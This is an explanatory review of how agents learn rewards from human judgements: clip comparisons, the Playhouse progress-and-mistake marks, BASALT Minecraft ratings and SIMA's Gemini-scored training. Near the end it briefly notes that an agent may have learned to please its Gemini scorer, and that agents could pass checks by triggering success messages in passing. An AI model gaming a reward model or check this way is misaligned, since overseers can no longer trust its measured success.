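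The delivery players had learned that the score was the whole point of the game, while for the volunteers it was only a reference for pairs they couldn't decide. The score is calculated from how near the gripper is to the handle and how far the window still has to move, and it ignores how graceful the movement is. Someone who picks the clip with the lower score may therefore be using a better standard than the formula.

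Most research on these methods treats choosing the clip with the lower total reward as an error, because researchers using simulated raters count the higher total as the right answer. In one simulation by Cao and colleagues, an existing method succeeded 16% of the time when they randomly flipped 10% of the simulated rater's labels. Their own method starts from a rough hand-written reward and uses the comparisons only to learn a correction. With one such reward, it still succeeded 99% of the time. But random flips are a poor imitation of the volunteers, who had a reason for departing from the total that a reward model could learn.

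### Does the end of a clip count for more?

In both models, the order of events has no effect in itself. The peak-end rule from psychology suggests that order does affect people's judgements, which lean towards the most intense moments of an experience and its end. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) describes this as a likely problem when people judge clips of agents. The researchers played their clips in an endless loop with no time limit so that participants could rewatch the early parts. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that raters have the bias or that looping removes it.

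There seems to be no direct evidence on whether raters give more weight to the beginning or the end of a clip of an agent. The nearest measurement comes from a video streaming study, *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (2020), in which viewers rated videos with poor picture quality in either the first or the last part. The end dominated the judgement of 60% of viewers, while the others gave more weight to the beginning or showed no clear leaning. Judging picture quality is a different task from judging whether a robot walked well, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, applying the same correction to all raters would be wrong for a large minority.

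People in the study by Knox and colleagues cared where the van ended up, which could be explained by either regret or end-weighting. Regret counts the final situation because of what can follow from it, whereas end-weighting occurs because the last moments are fresher in memory. A clean test would use two clips that start and finish in the same situations and contain the same events in a different order. For example, a robot could stumble and recover in the first half-second of one clip and in the last half-second of the other. The two clips would have equal sums of reward and equal regret, so a consistent preference for the clip with the early stumble would point to end-weighting.

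Some experiments use simulated "myopic" raters, programs that give later steps more weight. If a programmer makes each step count 0.9 times as much as the next one, the first step of a 50-step clip has less than 1% of the weight of the last. Such experiments can show whether a learning method would work with raters like these, but not whether people judge clips this way, because the programmer put the bias in.

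Any such bias probably does less harm in a 1.5-second clip, which a person can take in almost at once, than in a longer recording.

### Which steps earned the choice

Even when raters don't have this bias, training a reward model on their choices involves a credit assignment problem. The model only has to give the chosen clip a higher total, which it can do by raising the reward for every step a little. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this in a simulated task of unplugging a peg. The programmed reward was close to zero for more than 40% of steps and high for only a few, but a standard reward model assigned most steps similar rewards, between 0.4 and 0.5.

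Once the chosen clip leads by 5 points, the training penalty is below 0.01, so further training does little to identify which steps deserve credit for the lead.

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, estimate the important steps with a second network, which learns to predict what happens next from what has happened so far. To make a prediction, this network gives each earlier step an attention weight, a number for how much it relies on that step. The method then works as follows:

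1. The reward model scores every step in a clip and adds up the scores.
2. The method divides that total among the steps in proportion to their attention weights.
3. Training moves each step's score towards its share, while also fitting the raters' choices as usual.

A four-step clip with a score of 0.5 at each step has a total of 2. If the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the targets become 0.2, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.2. The third step might be when a gripper closes on a handle.

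The method reached a normalised success rate of 0.66 on simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the widely used clip-comparison method it builds on. Dividing the total evenly among the steps improved little or not at all on PEBBLE, so the attention weights help.

Verma and Metcalf justify the weights by arguing that people attend to the moments that help to predict what comes next. Their main experiments can't test this, because a program supplied all the labels by adding up a hand-written reward, counting every step equally. The results do show that the weights help to recover that reward, which is useful.

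Gao and colleagues take their weights from a demonstration, which in their experiments came from a trained agent, not a person. For every step in a clip, their method finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance *d* between them. The step's weight is

*w* = exp(−*d*/τ) / (the sum of exp(−*d*/τ) over all steps in the clip)

where exp(*x*) means eˣ and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The best setting they tried was 0.7. With that value and distances of 1.4, 1.4, 0 and 1.4, the weights come to about 0.10, 0.10, 0.71 and 0.10. The method multiplies each step's score by its weight before adding up the clip, so a rater's choice changes the score of the third step about seven times as strongly as that of any other.

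Weighting moments by how close they are to a good demonstration works better for successes than for mistakes. A good demonstration doesn't include a dropped cup, so when a robot drops one, that moment gets a large distance and a small weight, even though the drop may be why the rater chose the other clip.

The weighting often helped a great deal in the benchmark tests. With 200 simulated labels, agents trained with it closed a box in 41% of attempts, compared with 2% for the same method without weights. On the easier task of pulling a lever, the figures were 98% and 95%. When Gao and colleagues added their weights to Verma and Metcalf's redistribution scheme, success rates were lower on all three tasks they tried. They suspect that the scheme's extra training target conflicts with the raters' choices.

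They then repeated two tasks using 200 choices by experienced human annotators. The table gives the success rates. Preference Transformer learns how important each step is from the choices alone, and D-REX uses the demonstration to generate extra comparisons.

| Method | Closing a box | Sweeping an object into a hole |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a demonstration | 56% | 70% |
| Preference Transformer | 19% | 39% |
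| D-REX | 2% | 40% |

This is better evidence than simulated labels can provide, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because Preference Transformer had no demonstration to learn from and the human test left out the plain method without weights. A high success rate also doesn't mean that annotators based their choices on the heavily weighted steps. To check that, somebody would have to ask them which moments they had in mind.

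## Marking progress and mistakes in a simulated home

Comparing clips works best when every clip shows the same task. Episodes in DeepMind's Playhouse varied too much for that, so the Interactive Agents Team asked raters to compare moments within one recording. The raters marked where the agent made progress and where it went wrong, and the team trained a reward model on these marks.

### Why imitation came first

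The team published four studies between 2020 and 2022, and only the last used human marks for training. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) explains why the team didn't train on marks sooner. If an untrained agent fulfils one request in 1,000, a rater has to watch about 1,000 attempts before seeing a success. Until then, every attempt gets the same mark, so the agent learns nothing from the marks.

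The team therefore first trained agents to copy people. For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), pairs of people recorded 2.94 years of play in the Playhouse, with one making requests and the other carrying them out. An agent that learned to imitate the second person succeeded in more than 70% of its interactions with live partners, which was 75% of the human success rate.

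Programmed rewards would have made the raters unnecessary, but the team found them hard to write even for simple tests. A program that checks answers about colour has to accept "cyan" and "sky blue" as well as "blue". One that checks whether the agent lifted something needs a minimum height, and a sensible height for a duck makes little sense for a table. When the team later corrected its scoring of a counting test, the result changed by up to 30%.

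### Fourteen marks per episode

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters scanned through each recording with the mouse and read the dialogue alongside it. They placed a positive mark when the agent completed an instruction or got closer to completing it. They placed a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. The team illustrated this with a request to put an orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom:

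| Positive marks | Negative marks |
|---|---|
| Picks up the orange duck | Picks up something else |
| Moves into the bedroom | Wanders into a different room |
| Places the duck on the shelf | Places the duck somewhere else |
| | Says random words |
| | Knocks over other objects |

Raters also marked each of the agent's remarks. For example, if a person asked the agent to put the ball in the box and the agent asked whether they meant the white ball or the red one, raters gave the question a positive mark.

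Marking progress and mistakes makes it easier to judge an agent that completes a task but breaks a plate, because the rater can penalise the damage and still give credit for the finished task.

Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode, or about one every 21 seconds. Most episodes had a single rater and the average was 1.2, so each rater placed about 12 marks per episode. The Playhouse team spread its raters over more episodes, about 30,000 hours in total, rather than collecting several opinions on each item as HelpSteer3 did for text. It relied on the reward model to average out individual raters' habits.

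Some of these recordings showed two people playing together and contained long stretches of good behaviour. Others came from the co-pilot sessions and showed a mistake followed by its correction.

### A score for every moment

The team calls its method inter-temporal Bradley–Terry modelling, because it applies the Bradley–Terry formula to two moments in time. The reward model takes in an episode from its start up to some moment and gives it a single score, the utility. Training then goes through pairs of moments from the same episode and checks which marks lie between them. If the earlier moment has utility *u*₁ and the later one *u*₂, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives these rules:

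| Marks between the two moments | Effect of training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | Raises the later utility above the earlier one | ln(1 + e^(*u*₁ − *u*₂)) |
| Only negative | Lowers the later utility below the earlier one | ln(1 + e^(*u*₂ − *u*₁)) |
| None | Keeps the two equal | C × (*u*₂ − *u*₁)² |
| Both kinds | Ignores the pair | None |

The constant C sets the weight of the "no marks" rule. The formula in the paper's main text omits this rule and lets the penalty fall without limit, so the pseudocode is the better guide for rebuilding the method.

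Suppose the agent picks up a cup at 20 seconds, drops it at 45 and picks it up again at 70. The rater marks these moments positive, negative and positive. The marks divide the first 90 seconds into four stretches, and taking one moment from each gives six pairs:

| Pair of moments | Marks between them | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s and 30 s | + | 30 s scores higher |
| 30 s and 60 s | − | 30 s scores higher |
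| 60 s and 80 s | + | 80 s scores higher |
| 10 s and 60 s | +, − | Dropped |
| 30 s and 80 s | −, + | Dropped |
| 10 s and 80 s | +, −, + | Dropped |

Two moments from the same stretch, such as 25 and 40 seconds, have no mark between them, so training holds their utilities equal. With one moment per second, the 90 seconds contain 4,005 pairs. Of these, 1,625 become comparisons, 980 are held equal and 1,400 are left out. All 1,625 comparisons come from three clicks, so they repeat the same three judgements.

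The agent is holding the cup at 80 seconds, just as it was at 30 seconds. But because those pairs are excluded, nothing in this episode teaches the model that the second pick-up only made up for the drop. Utilities of 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the four stretches fit the marks, and so do 0, 1, 0.5 and 3.

Marks also don't show how much an event matters. How much utility jumps depends largely on how consistently raters mark similar events. If 80% of the marks on one kind of event are positive and 20% are negative, the penalty for those marks is lowest when utility rises by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. If raters often leave the event unmarked, the "no marks" rule makes the jump smaller. A trivial step that everybody marks can therefore raise utility more than an important one that many people overlook.

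To give the model more examples of failure, the team altered about a third of the episodes. It replaced either the instruction with one from another episode or the agent's remarks with unrelated ones, so that the behaviour no longer fitted the request.

### Reward as a change in utility

The team trained the agent to increase its utility as much as possible between the start and the end of an episode. This gain is the sum of all the changes along the way:

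U(end) − U(start) = (U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U_T − U_(T−1))

Every utility except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The reward for a single step can therefore be the change in utility during that step:

*r*_t = U_(t+1) − U_t

If the utilities in the cup example are 0, 1, 0.2 and 1.1, the agent receives +1 for the first pick-up, −0.8 for the drop and +0.9 for the second pick-up. The total is 1.1, which is the final utility minus the initial one. If the reward at every step had been the utility itself, the agent could have collected reward by standing still with the cup in its hand.

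Rewarding changes in utility also gives some protection against the loops that kept the virtual dogs from going home, because a loop that returns utility to its old value earns no net reward. This would be true of every loop if utility depended only on the present scene, but in the Playhouse reward model it depends on the whole episode so far, and training skips the pairs that could link the utility after a recovered mistake to the utility before it. A model that had learned utilities of 0, 1, 0.5 and 3 would give the agent a net reward for dropping the cup and picking it up again.

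When the changes in estimated progress are added up, an agent that fetches the cup at once gets the same total reward as one that fetches it in the last second. *World Potential Model* (2026), which also builds rewards from learned estimates of progress, uses a formula that favours early progress. Over three steps, an agent that reaches full progress at the first step and keeps it scores 1, while one that reaches it only at the third step scores ρ², where ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. With ρ at 0.9, the slower agent scores 0.81. The Playhouse team favoured early progress by discounting, which reduced the value of a reward by 4% for each step of delay.

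In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) points out that developers usually train reward models for text to score only the last token of an answer, so the scores at earlier tokens are noise. Nikulkov proposes training the score at each token to predict the final score. These predictions are still based on judgements of whole answers, whereas the Playhouse raters judged intermediate moments directly.

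### Judging the finished agents

The marks are used to train an agent, but the team still has to test whether it has improved. In the most direct test, a live partner made requests for five minutes and decided whether the agent had fulfilled them. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports that this usually took about 2,200 episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of interaction. The test also requires the agent to respond in real time, and the team's largest agent was too slow to take part.

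The same paper introduced a cheaper method, the Standardised Test Suite, which works as follows:

1. The team selects a scenario from recorded play, such as a request to touch a certain candle with a pillow.
2. The simulator replays the recording up to the request and forces the agent through the recorded actions.
3. The agent takes over and acts on its own for a fixed time.
4. A rater scans the new recording and marks the first success or the first failure.

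In the first version, each agent attempted 160 scenarios ten times each, which gave 1,600 recordings per agent to judge. This took less than a sixth of the human hours needed for live testing, and the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25% fewer raters.

The suite's ranking of agents correlated with the live ranking at 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.64 for scripted tests and only 0.46 for the agents' accuracy at predicting what a person would do next, which is what imitation training optimises.

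Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in live judging. The team found that people tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, but it doesn't report the size of the effect. For example, a weak agent might fulfil 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, while a strong agent fulfils 95% and 80%. With equal numbers of easy and hard requests, they would score 70% and 87.5%. But if 80% of the weak agent's requests were easy and only 40% of the strong agent's were, they would score 82% and 86%, shrinking the gap from 17.5 percentage points to 4. Replayed scenarios avoid this problem by giving every agent the same requests, as when language models answer the same prompt.

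In a live test, unlike a recorded one, the partner can react to the agent, for instance by stepping out of its way, and the judge has taken part in the episode. The 2020 study varied only the partner, because raters judged recordings in both conditions. The same agent succeeded 57% of the time with replayed partners and 59% with live ones. This small difference suggests that replaying the partner does little harm for simple requests, but the replayed condition excluded requests that needed a responsive partner, such as handing something over.

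Whether the judge took part in the episode could matter more when a request is ambiguous. In one episode from that study, a person facing a red toy aeroplane asked the other player to lift the object next to the magenta table. The other player lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table, and the researchers counted this as a success. Someone watching the recording can see that the action fits the words, but the person who made the request may have wanted the aeroplane.

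Recorded scenarios require the simulator to restore the exact situation in which the agent takes over. The team considers this probably unworkable outside simulation. The replayed partner also does nothing after the agent takes over, so the suite can't test a conversation with several turns.

The choice of scenarios can change the result too. In one experiment for the 2022 training study, the team replaced the recorded instructions used in training with instructions from a second agent that imitated people. Live partners rated the resulting agents about as highly as the usual ones. The new agents did clearly worse on a suite of requests that people had designed to challenge the agent, but no worse on a suite of easier requests. Live partners may not have made enough difficult requests to expose the weakness.

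### What the learned reward achieved

Training against live partners would have been too slow, so the team recreated recorded episodes and replayed the human partner's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The agent continued to imitate people as it learned from the reward. The team compared several sources of reward:

| What trained the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | Stopped improving on a scripted test of placing one object next to another |
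| Imitation and the reward learned from marks | Roughly doubled the success rate on that test and did significantly better on the Standardised Test Suite |
| Imitation and a model that predicted the marks directly | Beat imitation alone, but did significantly worse than the utility-based reward |
| Imitation and programmed rewards for six scripted tests | Did well on those tests but poorly on requests that people had made |

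In live interactions, partners judged the agent trained with the learned reward successful 89% of the time, significantly more often than the imitation agent. The paper gives this as 93% of the human success rate in two places and 92% in two others, which implies that people succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. Because people make easier requests of weaker agents, the live results may understate the improvement over imitation and overstate how close the agent came to human players.

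Training with the learned reward helped more than adding parameters did. An agent trained with it had 71 million parameters and beat an imitation agent with 165 million on the Standardised Test Suite. It also completed tasks faster. The gains were larger for moving and handling objects than for answering questions.

The model that predicted marks directly had the same network and the same data. At each step, it estimated the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark, then sampled from these to set the reward. The paper doesn't explain why this worked less well, but the rarity of marks may be one reason. The 2021 imitation agent received a new image 3.75 times a second, and at that rate a five-minute episode has 1,125 steps, of which only about 1% carry a mark. Predicting the exact step is hard when a rater may click slightly early or late. A late click changes few of the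 comparisons between moments, because the moments in most pairs are well before or after it. These experiments were preliminary, so a better-tuned version might do better.

The agent with programmed rewards failed on people's requests in the recorded suite. The paper says that the agent struggles when interacting with humans, but the evidence comes from those recordings, not live sessions. In the comparison, programmed rewards replaced human judgements, and six kinds of scripted instruction also replaced the wide range of requests that people had made. The result therefore shows that perfect rewards for a few tasks don't prepare an agent for ordinary requests. Nobody knew how to write rewards for a much wider range of tasks, so how an agent would do with them remains untested here.

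### Two rounds of tower building

A reward model needs new judgements as the agent improves, so the team tested whether a second round of marks would help with one kind of request, building a tower.

In the first round, people asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, specifying which objects to use or where to build. Raters marked the recordings, and the team trained a reward model on the marks, then used the model's rewards to train a new agent. In the second round, people gave the new agent similar requests in another 66,000 episodes. The team then retrained the reward model on both sets of episodes and used it to train another agent.

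Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people did on a test suite made for this task. Human performance is a lower bar than it may seem, since the average player scored only about 73% on the first version of the general suite, while experts came close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 failed human attempts on that suite. In 25, the player hadn't tried to do the task, and another 41 were due to raters' mistakes or strictness, or to ambiguous answers.

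It is also unclear why the second round helped. The second reward model was trained on new marks of a better agent's behaviour, but also on more than twice as much data. Collecting another 66,000 episodes with the original agent would have separated the two explanations.

### Detours that look like mistakes

The team worries that its method may produce short-sighted agents. People find it easier to judge what just happened than to predict its later effects, and the method gives every mark equal weight. An agent might then avoid an action that raters often mark as a mistake, even when a longer task requires it.

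The instructions can lead raters to mark necessary actions as mistakes. If an agent has to put a duck on a bedroom shelf that is already full, it must first take something off the shelf, but the instructions list picking up anything other than the duck as a mistake. They also list wandering into a different room, although an agent that doesn't know where the duck is may have to search for it.

A rater's negative mark could deter the Playhouse agent from such a detour even if the later success gained more points, because the agent discounted later rewards. Suppose clearing the shelf loses 1 point and placing the duck 20 seconds later gains 2. An agent that weighted all rewards equally would clear the shelf, since the total is positive. But if each of the Playhouse agent's training steps corresponded to one new image, at 3.75 a second, a reward lost half its value for every 4.5 seconds of delay.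 When the agent decides whether to clear the shelf, placing the duck would then be worth only about 0.09 points, far too little to make up for the lost point.

Raters with more foresight wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the discount would still shrink rewards for distant success. The agent also learns by imitating recordings of people, which helps counter the problem because people presumably clear full shelves when they have to.

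The team didn't test for short-sightedness, which had little chance to appear in its tasks. In the human recordings used for the 2021 agent, people spent an average of 39 seconds on each instruction. The team suggests collecting judgements of longer stretches of behaviour, but this would make feedback scarcer and bring back the credit assignment problem.

### What later projects used

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes marks within an episode as a distinct kind of feedback, called inter-temporal. It groups them with reward sketching, in which a rater scores progress throughout a recording. The survey recommends such feedback when a designer has no set of comparable episodes, which was the Playhouse team's situation.

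Several later projects at DeepMind relied on simpler judgements. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) reused success labels from the Standardised Test Suite, along with other Playhouse data, to train models that decide whether an agent has completed a task. Their training set had 546,887 trajectories. They compared a network designed for the suite with Flamingo, a general model already trained on large amounts of images and text. The table shows each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing gives 50%.

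| Test | Purpose-built network | Flamingo after training on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings of familiar tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Familiar tasks performed by new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New tasks performed by new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Both models worked on new agents, so it may be possible to reuse human judgements as agents improve. On new tasks, though, the purpose-built network did no better than guessing and Flamingo only slightly better. The reward model trained on marks used a different network and a different kind of label, so it might have done better or worse. The Playhouse team checked that its agents also earned high learned rewards in episodes held back from training, but those contained the same general kinds of request as the training episodes.

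*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in many games. When no program could detect success, five people typically judged each recording. The SIMA Team calls this its slowest and most expensive form of evaluation.

Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), still trains in the Playhouse, among other worlds. Raters again gave five success labels per video, and they also compared pairs of attempts at the same instruction. The team used a small set of these comparisons to adjust the scoring instructions for Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which then rated whole videos from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 improved at a game it hadn't trained on by learning from Gemini's ratings of its own attempts.

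The comparisons were possible because the SIMA Team collected many of its recordings as short tasks, each with one instruction and a preset starting point. These short tasks avoid the mismatched episodes that led the Playhouse team to use marks, but they leave out the five minutes of free conversation that made those episodes resemble ordinary life with a household robot.

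## Comparing whole attempts in video games

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 also gave every agent the same starting point, but their tasks took minutes and were partly a matter of taste. Contestants built agents for Minecraft, a game in which players explore, dig and build, and raters chose the better of two recorded attempts. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed four tasks:

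- Find a naturally formed cave.
- Make a waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic photograph of it. Minecraft has no camera, so whatever the agent sees when it throws a snowball counts as the photograph.
- Build a pen beside a village house and bring a pair of farm animals into it.
- Build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

None of these tasks had a scoring rule. A program could check whether water is falling, but not whether the view is scenic. Shah and colleagues also wanted a game in which an agent couldn't work out its task from the game alone. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so even agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well. Nothing in Minecraft favours building a pen over wandering into the forest, so an agent has to learn from people what to do.

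### Two videos and a page of questions

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains the judgements from the 2022 contest and the form raters filled in. Each rater read the task description, could look at examples of good attempts, and watched two videos from the same generated world. After answering questions about details, the rater chose the left player, the right player or a draw, and wrote at least 100 characters to justify the choice.

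On the waterfall form, raters answered six detailed questions. They said whether each player made a waterfall and whether each video ended with the player looking at it. They also judged which player moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human-like. For the pen and the house, raters also said whether each player had harmed the village, for instance by attacking villagers. They recorded this damage separately but still decided how much it should count in their overall choice.

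The dataset contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The work took 273 hours, which gives

273 × 60 / 3,049 ≈ 5.4 minutes per comparison

The paper's appendix gives 5.12 minutes and doesn't explain the difference. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two clips, so a BASALT comparison took roughly 65 to 110 times as long. Each BASALT comparison also produced more information, with about nine answers (27,905 across the dataset) and written reasons that average 37 words. The organisers spent $14,849, almost $5 per comparison.

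Even so, some raters probably didn't watch everything. Raters took 6.3 minutes on average to compare two attempts at building a house, while human demonstrations of that task averaged 6.5 minutes each. Watching two videos of that length at normal speed would take 13 minutes, though the agents' videos may have been shorter. A rater who skipped to the finished house could easily miss an attack on a villager halfway through.

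The contest organisers accepted only workers who had completed at least 10,000 tasks, had an approval rate of 99% and passed a quiz about Minecraft. They then read the workers' written reasons and threw out poor answers. In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) say that asking for reasons helped substantially with this filtering, and they recommend it for future contests.

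In 2021, the first year, a small group of contractors did the judging, and 80% of comparisons ended in a draw. In 2022, between 27% and 44% did, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the raters had changed too, so the cause of the drop is unclear. A draw between two agents that both fail takes time to judge and does little to rank them.

### From choices to ratings

The organisers turned the choices into ratings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games. TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each agent: μ, its estimated skill, and σ, the uncertainty of that estimate. It assumes that an agent's performance varies randomly around its skill from one attempt to the next, by an amount β, and that the better performance wins. Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

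P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the prediction depends on the difference between two scores. Here, though, uncertainty about either agent pulls the prediction towards 50%.

TrueSkill usually starts every competitor at μ = 25 and σ = 8.3, with β = 4.2. If A wins its first comparison with B, A's rating rises to 29.2 and B's falls to 20.8, while σ shrinks to 7.2 for both. A's predicted chance of winning again is 76%. If many earlier comparisons had left both at 25 with a σ of 1, the same result would have moved each rating by just 0.13.

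BASALT used the uncertainty in each agent's rating to decide which videos to show next, choosing the pairs whose result should reduce it most. These uncertainties also help anyone who later adds a new agent to the 17 in the dataset, because the new agent's rating moves quickly while the established ratings barely change. Elo, the rating system used in chess, doesn't estimate this uncertainty.

A TrueSkill rating covers all of an agent's videos, so one careless rater has little influence on it. The organisers rescaled the ratings within each task to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged each agent's ratings over the four tasks.

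| Agent | Average rating | Waterfall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| UniTeam, in second place | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Agent acting at random | −1.35 | −1.29 |

The human experts were two of the researchers who wrote the *BEDD* paper, so they presumably knew very well what the tasks required.

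These ratings depend on which other players are included in the calculation, so an agent's score can change even when its behaviour doesn't. The account of the 2022 contest gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09 in its text and 0.73 in its results table, without explaining the difference. Rescaling the scores of the 11 teams in that table without the humans, the baseline and the random agent gives GoUp about 2.25, so the higher figure probably leaves out the human players.

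### What the waterfall rating hides

GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as the human experts did, so a success label based only on whether there was a waterfall would have given them similar scores. But raters judged the agent clearly worse on the other questions, including the choice of location and the quality of the photograph. From the overall ratings alone, a developer would learn that people did better, but not whether to work on how the agent pours water or on how it takes the picture.

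GoUp's design may explain the pattern. The team used a model trained on online gameplay videos to walk around, image detectors to find a suitable target, and hand-written code for the parts of the task that people could describe exactly. It is easier to describe how to pour out a bucket than what makes a good view. The organisers' imitation baseline in 2021 had a different weakness. It learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically didn't make any, presumably because pouring water was a tiny fraction of the actions in the demonstrations.

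For the cave task, the questions also gave a much more specific clue about what went wrong than a low rating would. GoUp's agent was reasonably good at reaching places where caves were likely, but it still struggled to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect that the problem was its cave detector.

The evidence for these details is thin. They come from 394 comparisons among the six agents in the table. If those comparisons were spread evenly over the tasks and pairs of agents, only about 33 included a waterfall attempt by GoUp.

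Organisers can also use detailed questions to check the raters. An agent acting at random should score badly on every question except whether it avoided harming the village, since it rarely achieves enough to damage anything. If raters praised its choice of location, the organisers would have reason to distrust their answers.

### The contest and human feedback

The organisers wanted to encourage training from human feedback, but they let teams use almost any method, and a partly scripted agent won. A team called KAIROS kept closer to the organisers' aim by combining imitation with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of videos. Its average rating was −0.36, slightly below the imitation baseline, but one of the contest's advisers awarded it a research prize.

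This result is weak evidence about how well comparisons can train an agent when there are enough of them. The organisers retrained the finalists with at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. Ten hours is enough for about 110 comparisons at 5.4 minutes each, though a shorter form would allow more. Christiano and colleagues used 700 quick choices to teach a simulated robot a single movement.

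### Minecraft agents since then

The BASALT ratings are now out of date. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four agents that defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They started in a new world, died 605 times and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

The game server logged the win, so no rater had to judge it. Watching everything the four players did would have taken about 109 hours, so it would be impractical for a rater to compare two such runs in full. The agents read the game state as text and acted by writing programs, whereas BASALT agents had to work from screen images with a keyboard and mouse.

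Other agents do play through the human interface. The agent in *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) can craft an iron pickaxe from scratch. *SIMA 2* describes an agent that completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories without training on the game, while its predecessor did so in two. As a rough comparison, people new to the game succeeded in about 19% of first attempts on 16 of these tasks.

All of these tasks have definite outcomes, so they are easy to score, but they don't test things like taking the photograph or matching the village style. The agents' success therefore doesn't show how they would do on the original BASALT tasks. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), existing Minecraft agents still learn from some combination of expert demonstrations and hand-designed rewards.

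### Expert players as judges

The first SIMA agent's tasks mostly took less than about ten seconds. Its developers used a program to check success wherever they could, as *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* explains:

| Evidence of success | Example | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | The green cube has left the floor | Research environments that reveal their state |
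| On-screen text | A message confirms that the player collected carbon | Games that announce the result |
| Human verdict | The agent took the pitchfork from the right person | Any game, but slowly and at higher cost |

The SIMA Team used human judges who had played the game in question for at least 16 hours. BASALT asked for only about five hours of experience with Minecraft. Expertise matters more for tasks that depend on knowing the game, such as comparing the cost of two items in a crafting menu.

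The judges failed any attempt that began with an irrelevant action, even if the agent then completed the task. Under this rule, experienced human players succeeded in only 60% of a set of tasks in the space exploration game No Man's Sky. One player, for example, failed for opening a starship menu before recharging a mining beam. The judges didn't know that they were watching people. The SIMA agent succeeded in 34% of these tasks, and a version that never saw the instructions succeeded in 11%.

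The human result makes the agent's 34% easier to interpret because it shows that a perfect score wasn't a realistic standard. The 11% shows that an agent could pass some tests just by doing something plausible. A rule against irrelevant actions guards against such lucky successes, but it could penalise useful detours in longer tasks, much as negative marks could in the Playhouse.

Suppose that each of a video's five judges is right 80% of the time, that they make mistakes independently, and that the majority decides. The verdict is then right with probability

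10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

If an instruction is ambiguous, the judges may all favour the same wrong reading, and adding more judges won't help. The SIMA Team warns that disagreement over ambiguous tasks may make a 100% success rate impossible. BASALT instead collected one judgement on each of many pairs of attempts and combined them with TrueSkill.

The SIMA 2 team made the automatic checks stricter. In some tasks, the on-screen text must stay visible for several seconds, so an agent no longer passes by triggering a message on its way somewhere else. Other tasks limit how much the agent may do after finishing, to test whether it can detect that it has finished. These checks measure intention only indirectly, but they cost far less than five expert viewings.

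### Gemini as the source of reward

*SIMA 2*, published in December 2025, describes how the agent learned a new game from Gemini's scores, without a person judging every attempt. One Gemini model proposes a task that the agent can probably do from its current position. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the video out of 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. A score of 50 or more counts as success. Such models have also begun to score recordings of robots.

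The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to the agent. At first, the agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than experienced human players'.

Since Gemini supplied both the training rewards and these final scores, the agent may partly have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. In a separate test, after training on tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent followed a person's instructions through the early stages of the game and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the untrained version. This result is more convincing because whether the agent built a shelter doesn't depend on how Gemini judges the video.

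The direct evidence that Gemini judges as people do is weak. The team used human comparisons to adjust Gemini's instructions, but doesn't report how often Gemini's scores matched those comparisons, or whether they also matched human comparisons it hadn't used.

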